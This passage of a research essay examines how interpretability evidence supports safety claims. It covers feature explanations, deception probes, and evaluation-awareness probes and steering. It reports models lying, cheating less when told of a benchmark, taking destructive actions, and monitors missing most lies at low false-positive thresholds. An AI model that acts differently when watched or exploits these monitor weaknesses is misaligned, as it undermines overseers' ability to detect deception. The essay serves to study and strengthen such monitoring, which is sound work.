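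The team compared the agent with Neuronpedia on ten features from each of four layers in three models. A language model wrote sentences from each explanation, and a sentence counted as a success if it pushed the feature above half its maximum on the original ten texts. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 0.30 for Neuronpedia and 0.59 for the agent. Simulation scores differed less, at 0.64 and 0.71 respectively. These are rough estimates from 120 features, but they fit the "2001" example, in which an overly broad explanation barely lowers the simulation score.

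The success rate has the opposite weakness of favouring narrow explanations. If a feature fires on both "can't" and "cannot", the explanation "can't" can get a perfect score, since every test sentence contains "can't". Only a text that doesn't fit the explanation could reveal that the feature also fires on "cannot". The agent is instructed to propose at least one hypothesis about what won't activate the feature, and testing it might lead the agent to "cannot".

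### Features that stay inactive on similar text

When a feature stays inactive on a text that fits its explanation, the explanation may be too broad, or the feature may fire erratically on its own concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to separate these possibilities by leaving the explanation out. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 passages that activate a feature and wrote ten new ones like them. The share of new passages that activate the feature is its sensitivity. (Unlike sensitivity in medicine, this measure is closer to precision than to recall, since it starts from texts that fit and asks how many activate the unit.)

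The team applied the method to an SAE with about a million features. Among 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about one in 16) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed on at least half of the new passages. Twenty-three of them had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The test is noisy because it uses only ten passages per feature. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 23 lowest scores.

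Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't seem to be the cause either. Raters who didn't know each text's source compared it with passages that activate the feature. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from those passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Still, a feature may depend on something readers overlook, such as one preceding word. The test also left out 79% of the sampled features because they were too rare or stopped firing when the team shortened their passages.

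Some failures come more from the SAE's activation rule than from meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features of TopK SAEs, which allow k features to be active at once, stay active after a paraphrase. When k rose from 32 to 128, the average for fairly rare features (activation frequencies between 0.5% and 5%) fell from 0.65 to 0.50. A larger k puts the cut-off where many features have similar values, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out after the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

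A researcher can check for this by recording the feature's value before thresholding, as with the mild insults that nearly activated the insult neuron. How to interpret the result also depends on the claim being tested. A feature that responds to a particular phrase should stop firing when a paraphrase removes the phrase, and this refutes only the claim that the feature encodes the phrase's meaning.

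The two studies differ on whether the size of an SAE affects its sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports almost no effect of size once k is fixed, but its largest SAE had only 12,288 features.

### Reasoning features and cue words

Features for reasoning are a harder case because reasoning usually comes with its own vocabulary. Researchers often look for these features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and keeping those whose activations differ most, but worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether features chosen this way respond to reasoning or to the words that accompany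 it.

They sampled 1,000 texts from a set of hard mathematics problems with written reasoning, 1,000 from a broader set of questions with reasoning, and 1,000 from the Pile. They cut each text to 64 tokens. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's d, which is its average activation on reasoning text minus its average activation on ordinary text, with the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest d.

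Next, they found the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or inserting two common pairs, and classified each feature by its largest response. The table gives the range across 14 configurations, which combine seven model layers with the two reasoning sets.

| Class | Increase in activation (Cohen's d) | Share of the 100 features |
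|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

Adding the first three classes gives the paper's main result, that 45–90% of the features responded. Eight more configurations, with three other models and two other ways of ranking features, widen the range to 43–96%.

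The weak responses are easy to overinterpret. If activations followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with inserted tokens activates the feature more than an unedited text 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. The large effects are better evidence. Even when the best of eight methods is chosen, chance alone would push fewer than 1% of features above 0.2 with 500 texts in each group.

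Averages can also exaggerate the response. Of the 14 configurations in the table, the one with the fewest responding features had an average activation that rose from 417 to 550 after insertion, almost matching the 558 for reasoning text. Its median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

The baseline inputs here were unedited texts. Inserting the same number of random words would show how much of the response depends on the chosen tokens. Even a large response shows only that the chosen tokens are enough to raise the activation. A feature that responds to both reasoning and the word "therefore" could still count as token-driven.

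### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features for cue words:

1. Suppose that a model's activation on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one reasoning text to the next, spread evenly over many directions.
2. SAE training penalises feature activations, with a weight λ. In the simplified model, the best solution subtracts λ/2 from the size of every component and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero.
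3. The cue is one large component, so it loses little. The rest consists of many small components, most of which disappear.
4. When researchers compare reasoning with ordinary text, they therefore find a feature for the cue.

For example, if both parts have an average squared length of 1 and λ is 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other part keeps about 50% if it covers four directions. If it covers 100, each component has a typical size of 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.2, and the part keeps only about 1%. The team proves a similar result for TopK SAEs.

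The argument is weakest at its first step, which assumes rather than shows that models represent reasoning diffusely. If all reasoning texts instead shared a direction for reasoning itself, the SAE would preserve that direction for the same reason that it preserves the cue. The team presents the argument as motivation for the experiments, which seems right.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

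For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, the team used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples, testing at most 20 features per configuration. They gave Gemini the tokens and texts that most strongly activated each feature, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, Gemini generated five texts that followed the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that had activated the feature.

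A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it pushed the feature above half of its maximum on reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

One feature fired on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately." Another fired on a first-person solution to a subtraction problem about stickers, but not on an impersonal description of the same subtraction. Gemini classified none of the 248 features it examined in the 14 main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature, and none of the 126 in the other eight configurations.

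Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Someone planning how to pack china is arguably reasoning. One paraphrase about multiplication recommends patterns and shortcuts without calculating anything, so a real reasoning feature might well stay inactive on it. Gemini also wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, whereas Tian and colleagues had people rate their texts blind.

The results concern single features chosen by contrast, and the team notes that reasoning could be spread across many features. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly conclude that activation patterns alone don't establish abstract reasoning, and that counterexamples can weaken the interpretation that they reflect it.

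### Could any explanation survive?

All 374 features failed the search, but a determined search will probably refute almost any short explanation, including useful ones, because short explanations leave things out. If a search refutes every bad explanation and 95% of good ones, a refutation raises the odds that an explanation is bad by only about 5%.

One could answer this by running the same search on a feature whose explanation should hold, such as the "papers" feature that Heap and colleagues found in a random network. The 374 failures would mean little if Gemini refuted "the word 'papers'" just as quickly, and a good deal more if it couldn't.

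Explanations and features can pass milder tests. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 97% of the sentences written from the SAGE agent's explanations strongly activated the feature. Most of the features Tian and colleagues tested stayed active on most of the new passages. However, neither team kept searching until it found a failure.

A related objection is that the inputs may never occur in use. Ordinary text with three unrelated words stuck on the front is unnatural, and so is Gemini's sentence in which someone "first comprehensively filtered the water supply", but the sentence about packing china could appear on any website about moving house.

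### Existence and rate

A single counterexample can refute a claim about every input, such as "this feature fires on reasoning however it's worded", but it doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong.

In the corpus of a million passages, 100 activate the "stop" feature and another 500 contain "stop" without activating it. Suppose that two of those 500 say "DON'T STOP" in capitals. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" then has a precision of 98% (100/102), while "the word 'stop'" has a precision of only 17% (100/600). Yet a researcher could easily write three counterexamples to each explanation, and the two lists would look equally damaging.

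When a search stops at a fixed number of counterexamples, the number of attempts is more useful than the number of counterexamples, which doesn't indicate the error rate. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 of these needed at most two. For those 115 features, at least three in ten of Gemini's attempts of each kind succeeded. This makes the result considerably stronger than if Gemini had needed thousands of attempts to find each counterexample.

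Even so, this is the success rate of a writer aiming at a suspected weakness. Anyone who knows about the capitals could refute the "stop" explanation on every attempt, although such passages make up only 2% of the passages that fit the explanation. Likewise, if 50 attempts produce no counterexample, the 95% upper limit on that writer's success rate is about 6%, but another writer might succeed immediately.

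Researchers who test language models have had the same argument over benchmarks built from examples that some model gets wrong. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) recommends instead improving ordinary sampled test sets by giving them consistent labels and enough examples to detect real differences.

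A researcher studying a neuron can often turn a counterexample into a rate by counting how often the pattern behind it occurs. A keyword search would find both passages with "DON'T STOP" in capitals, but a classifier would have to label a large sample of the corpus to find first-person planning without reasoning. The researcher can then test passages with the pattern and weight the results by how common it is.

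### Reporting the search

Readers can't judge a counterexample without knowing how hard it was to find. A paper should state who or what wrote the candidates, what that writer knew about the unit, how many candidates the writer tried, when the writer stopped, and how many candidates succeeded. The paper should also publish the failed candidates.

Researchers need to check separately whether the inputs are natural, because this can greatly change the result. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used automated attacks to alter texts so that language models would misclassify them. On a sentiment task, the attacks succeeded 63% of the time on average. When the team counted only altered texts that passed human review, the success rate fell to 6%.

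Adversarial selection also tends to pick out disputed cases. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered test sets with 18 models and found that human annotators disagreed disproportionately often on the remaining examples. Explanations of neurons are often vague enough to cause similar disagreement. More than 30% of OpenAI's contain the phrase "related to", and someone testing "mentions of pizza and related food items" has to decide whether a sentence about mozzarella fits. If several people judge each text without seeing the neuron's activation, the researcher can separate clear errors from disputes over wording.

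Phang and colleagues found signs that adversarial examples lower the performance of the model used to select them more than that of other models. Texts written to expose one explanation's errors will likewise tend to lower that explanation's score the most. A fair comparison of two explanations would give each the same search budget, then score both on all the texts from both searches, including the failed attempts.

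## Which baselines a safety claim needs

Researchers score an explanation by how well a concept predicts a unit's activation. A safety monitor does the reverse, using the activation as a test for a concept such as deception.

The two-by-two table stays the same, but its ratios now answer different questions.

| Ratio | When scoring an explanation | When using the unit as a monitor |
|---|---|---|
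| Share of activating inputs that are deceptive | Recall | How often an alarm is right |
| Share of deceptive inputs that activate the unit | Precision | Catch rate |
| Share of non-activating inputs that are honest | Specificity | How often silence is right |

A unit can have an excellent explanation score and still be nearly useless for ruling out deception. The unit in the earlier example fires on 1 input in 1,000, and its explanation has a balanced accuracy of 0.925 and a precision of 1.8%. If that explanation were "deception", a monitor based on the unit would catch only 1.8% of deceptive inputs. When the unit was silent, the input would be honest 95.0% of the time, compared with 94.9% for all inputs.

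Safety arguments make four claims about such a unit, and each needs a different baseline.

| Claim | Baseline it needs | Baseline that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The unit means deception, not something that accompanies it | Honest inputs with the same accompaniments | Random text |
| When the unit fires, deception is likely | A random sample of the traffic to be monitored | Balanced or deliberately difficult sets |
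| When the unit is silent, deception is absent | Deceptive inputs found without using the unit | The unit's top examples, or any number of honest inputs |
| Changing the unit changes the behaviour | Equally large changes to other units | The unmodified model alone |

The same claims and baselines apply to probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Most of the recent evidence on deception comes from probes.

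### Deception or something that accompanies it

Lies tend to come with particular words, incentives and settings, much as worked solutions come with "therefore", a word that misled searches for reasoning features. The controls should be honest inputs that share these cues, such as a role-played liar, an essay about fraud or a sincere denial. If the baseline is random text, which has none of these cues, a unit that responds to any one of them would look like a deception unit.

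*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama models 149 prompts that tempted them to trade on inside information. It compared average SAE activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals, and the two groups separated clearly. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These features may well track trading rather than dishonesty. Responses that carry out a legal trade would have been better controls than refusals.

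*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more careful design. It avoids the question of intent by training probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. Half of its 163,016 transcripts contain a falsehood. In most transcripts, the assistant first answers truthfully or untruthfully, and the researchers then add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a truthful or untruthful reply. Because all four combinations appear, neither an earlier lie nor the word "yes" on its own reveals whether the final reply is false. The researchers also controlled for length and number of messages.

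Nearly all of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so a probe could learn to detect contradictions instead of lies. To test this, the team used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having the first model's goal, so the first was lying and the second was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell which denial was the lie. The best probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false positives.

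This is strong evidence that a probe can detect more than wording. But only the lying model had been trained on that goal, so the probe might be responding to a familiar topic. The control would be the same model truthfully admitting the goal. The team often scores the difference between a "yes" and a "no" to the same question, which would cancel a constant response to the topic.

*AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. But GLM hadn't generated the false statements, so the probe could only use what GLM extracted from reading the text. Such a probe can be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show what Gemini believed.

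In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that they are transgressive. The natural baseline for this claim is the same actions done with permission, such as deleting files the user asked it to delete. If the relevant features are just as active when the model has permission, they track deletion rather than wrongdoing.

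### Test awareness and the format of tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test results too reassuring. Researchers often look for this recognition by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The two differ in layout as well as purpose. Benchmark questions follow fixed templates, often with four lettered options.

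Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of prompt purpose and layout. Devbunova trained the standard probe on benchmark questions and chat requests of matched length, and a "paired" probe on all four groups in the table. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
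|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Chat requests | 0% | 0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe has a balanced accuracy of 99.4% on the two groups it was trained on, but only 51% across all four groups, which is close to chance. Rewriting chat requests in a formal academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than the tone.

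Devbunova concludes that the paired probe found a real signal of context, but this is less certain than the finding that the standard probe failed. The paired probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The conversational test items are opening lines from the dialogue dataset MuTual, and a single opening line hardly looks like a test. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the chat requests and may have left traces of its own style. Testing the probe on sources absent from its training data would help settle the question.

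Minimal pairs avoid some of these problems. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%, so extra text at the start doesn't have this effect on every model. The result is tentative and comes from one task. A neutral line of the same length would be a useful control, as would one that mentions behaviour but not a benchmark.

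Anthropic also measures test awareness from internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect test awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 on 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

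An investigator who can see that a scenario is contrived may find test awareness in ambiguous readouts. The 43% would be easier to interpret against a baseline score for ordinary deployment transcripts, if the investigator didn't know which transcripts came from contrived scenarios.

### How often an alarm is right

To estimate how often an alarm is right, a researcher needs controls drawn at random from the traffic the monitor will run on. The precision formula uses the false positive rate on those controls and the frequency of deception. Deliberately difficult controls overstate the false positive rate, and ordinary chat can understate it.

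In 2025 the safety lab Apollo Research published a deception probe with a threshold meant to produce 1% false positives on ordinary chat. Suppose 5% of a service's traffic is role-play or discussion of lying, and a probe with such a threshold wrongly fires on 40% of it. The overall false positive rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%, and two-thirds of the false positives come from that 5% of traffic.

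Even the 1% may not be a share of replies. *Did you lie?* (2026) replicated Apollo's results only with the threshold rule in the released code. The published method averages the token scores in each reply, then sets the threshold so that 1% of the averages exceed it. The code instead sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the replies.

These rules can give very different thresholds because reply averages vary less than individual token scores. Suppose token scores follow a normal distribution, each reply has 100 tokens, and a quarter of the variance lies between replies. Then only about 2 honest replies in a million would have an average above the 99th percentile of token scores. The difference matters because, according to *Did you lie?*, the original researchers warned that small changes, such as the choice of layer, caused the share of lies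 caught to swing widely.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss many deceptive transcripts when its false positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts at a threshold set to give 2% false positives on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts were deceptive and these false positive rates applied per transcript, the probe would catch about 57 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flag about 2,000 others at the 2% threshold. At the 1% threshold, it would catch about 19 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

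| False positive rate | Deceptive transcripts caught | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The stricter threshold halves the false positives but loses two-thirds of the true positives, so each alarm is less likely to be correct. Treating the rates as per-transcript is also a favorable assumption. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a transcript and errors are independent, a 2% false positive rate per turn would flag 18% of honest ten-turn transcripts.

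Some monitors set their threshold by rank instead. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a pipeline that flags training transcripts with 99th-percentile feature activations. If the percentile is calculated over the same transcripts, the pipeline flags about 1% of them regardless of how many contain wrongdoing. This is a sensible way to choose what people read first, but the number of flags doesn't show how common wrongdoing is.

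### From a quiet feature to an honest model

The most tempting safety argument uses silence:

1. An SAE feature has the label "deception", and the label is right.
2. The feature responds to every kind of deception that matters.
3. It responds to them in the setting under study.
4. Its activation is low enough to count as quiet.
5. Therefore, the model is not deceiving anyone.

Most labels come from text that activates a feature, and much of the text about deception is honest, such as a news report on a fraud trial. A feature labelled for deception may therefore respond to the topic rather than to lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues had language models play a game in which a player with a secret role gains by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only two trials. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political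 speech" stayed inactive in most of the lies examined. Only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably, and it might also fire on honest players, since the game is about secret roles.

These results are preliminary and come from small samples, but they are enough to show that a "deception" label can't be accepted without checking.

The premise about the kinds of deception is probably the weakest. A model can make false statements (falsification), leave out something important (concealment) or give an evasive answer (equivocation). *AgentDecept* tested a combined detector for all three, and the catch rate at 2% false positives fell from 56.8% to 35.9%. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude statements that are misleading but true, so a negative result from their probes is no evidence that such statements are absent.

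To measure how often a feature misses lies, a researcher needs deceptive inputs collected without reference to the feature. Adding more honest inputs doesn't help, because an honest input can't reveal a missed lie. If the deceptive examples come from a search for the feature's strongest activations, the catch rate is 100% by construction. Even if the feature fires on all of 100 independently collected lies, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3%, and that limit applies only to lies of the sort collected.

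A detector that works in one setting can fail in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that earlier probes were ineffective on the hidden-goal test that their own probes passed. Their training data are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, which is a limitation for monitoring models that reason at length before they act.

A monitor stays silent more often when its threshold is set to avoid false alarms. If it has catch rate c and false positive rate q, silence multiplies the odds of deception by (1 − c)/(1 − q). For the falsification probe, again treating its rates as rates per transcript, this factor is 0.44 at the 2% threshold and 0.82 at the 1% threshold, so silence at the 1% threshold lowers the odds of deception by only 18%. For the hidden-goal probe, which has a 94% catch rate and a 3% false positive rate, the factor is 0.06.

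A low rate of deception can hide the problem. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, 99.9% of the transcripts the monitor doesn't flag will be honest even if the monitor is switched off. A report should therefore state how much the absence of a flag changes the odds that a transcript is deceptive, as well as how often unflagged transcripts are honest.

The argument from silence works only if a researcher has measured the catch rate on a wide range of lies, in the relevant setting and at the threshold actually used. Nobody seems close to doing this for labelled SAE features. The hidden-goal result is much better, but it concerns a trained probe and one type of lie.

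### Changing the unit

Researchers often test whether a unit affects behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector in the model's activations while it runs. Any sufficiently large vector can disrupt a model, so comparing the steered model only with the unmodified one isn't enough.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the model's tests at release, gives one of the better-controlled examples. It reports that several features for fake or fictional content became more active on misalignment tests during training. For comparison, it also reports how feature activations changed over training on randomly selected pretraining documents and generic chat questions. Activations barely changed on the documents. They changed a lot on the chat questions, but mostly for features that track conversation formatting.

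The team then suppressed 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, the unmodified model took no misaligned actions. Suppressing some of the vectors raised the rate to as much as 8–9%, though for most vectors it stayed at 5% or below. Suppressing ten random SAE features, whose vectors were the same size as those of the chosen features, produced no misaligned actions.

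Assuming each of those random features was tested on all 100 scenarios, they gave no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs, so chance can't plausibly explain eight misaligned actions in 100 runs, even for the best of 14 vectors. Chance could explain a vector that produced only one, since a result like that would occur about 9% of the time by luck.

The control rules out the explanation that any strong push causes misbehaviour, but it leaves others open. The team matched the random features in size to the chosen features, but not to the contrast vectors, which it scaled differently. A random feature may also have little to do with these scenarios. Features that are active on the same prompts but unrelated to testing would be better controls. The feature for structured document formatting, which the card lists among those that became more active on these scenarios, would be a good choice.

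The same list includes a feature for refusals and cautious language. Suppressing it might increase misbehaviour without affecting test awareness. That result would support a rival explanation that Anthropic acknowledges: the chosen vectors may mix test awareness with ethical behaviour.

The effect also didn't generalise well. On 50 research-sabotage scenarios, suppression produced at most a few misaligned actions, and on a financial-crimes test it produced none. *Tim Hua's Shortform* points out that steering the later Claude Opus 4.5 reduced how often it mentioned being tested but hardly changed its misbehaviour. This could mean that Opus 4.5 relied less on recognising tests, or that the steering failed to remove some unspoken awareness of being tested.

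Steering also doesn't show that a unit matters when nobody is steering. Anthropic checked this with 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among those that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance.

Negative results need controls as well. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 deception-related features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down, and the model kept lying about its role. Steering a feature for bananas, however, did stop the model from mentioning them. This positive control shows that the steering tool worked, so the failure with deception more likely lies in the features or their labels. The failure doesn't show that deception is impossible to steer.

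### Does the label need to be right?

Many researchers would say that all this asks too much. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving safety problems directly, with empirical feedback on whether the methods work. The paper's argument is strongest for monitoring. A monitor that catches real sabotage is worth running even if nobody can say exactly what it detects, just as a blood test can be useful before anyone understands its link to the disease.

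Good evidence supports them. In test environments where an agent secretly pursues a side task, the strongest probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probes also take far less compute to run. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons usually beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but tend to lose to classifiers trained on labelled data. A claim of usefulness needs comparisons like these with simple alternatives.

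Nanda and colleagues use the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a case study. The misalignment tests had stopped working because the model recognised them. When a vector for test awareness was subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues describe the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic more cautiously suggests that recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles.

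*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, argues that its central gap is that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task they use to measure progress had stopped tracking the real goal. The same problem arises in the Sonnet 4.5 case, where without the random features, researchers couldn't have ruled out that the 8% was damage from steering, which would have made the "useful" result an artefact.

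So the pragmatic view removes only one of the four requirements. A useful alarm doesn't need a faithful label, but it still needs a measured false positive rate on real traffic. The view is most convincing where people review every alarm, because they will find the false ones. It is much less convincing when a monitor raises no alarm, since nobody reviews those transcripts. Real deception is also rare, so a monitor will often encounter kinds that no one could include in its tests. Relying on it in those cases means trusting that it tracks deception itself, so it matters again whether the label is faithful.

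Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to near-term safety work, partly because it is concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning could then miss more problems, so it is more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations.

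*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers check their main findings with independent methods. If deception appears in the descriptions for a suspicious transcript, a reader also needs to know how often it appears in those for similar honest transcripts.

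Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its safety argument as numbered claims, which makes it easier to ask what baseline each one needs. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many of the field's monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

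### What a report should disclose

In addition to the items on the checklist from van der Ben and colleagues, a report that bases a safety claim on a unit or probe should state:

- which of the four claims it makes, and how it defines the behaviour;
- where the controls came from, how many there were of each kind, and the probability of selecting each one;
- what the controls share with the cases, and any remaining differences in format, length, source or authorship;
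- the data and exact rule behind the threshold, including whether it applies to tokens, turns or whole transcripts;
- the catch rate and false positive rate at that threshold, for each kind of input, with the expected frequency of the behaviour;
- how the researchers found the deceptive examples, and whether they used the unit to find them;
- for steering, the number, size and type of comparison vectors, with the results for every vector tried.
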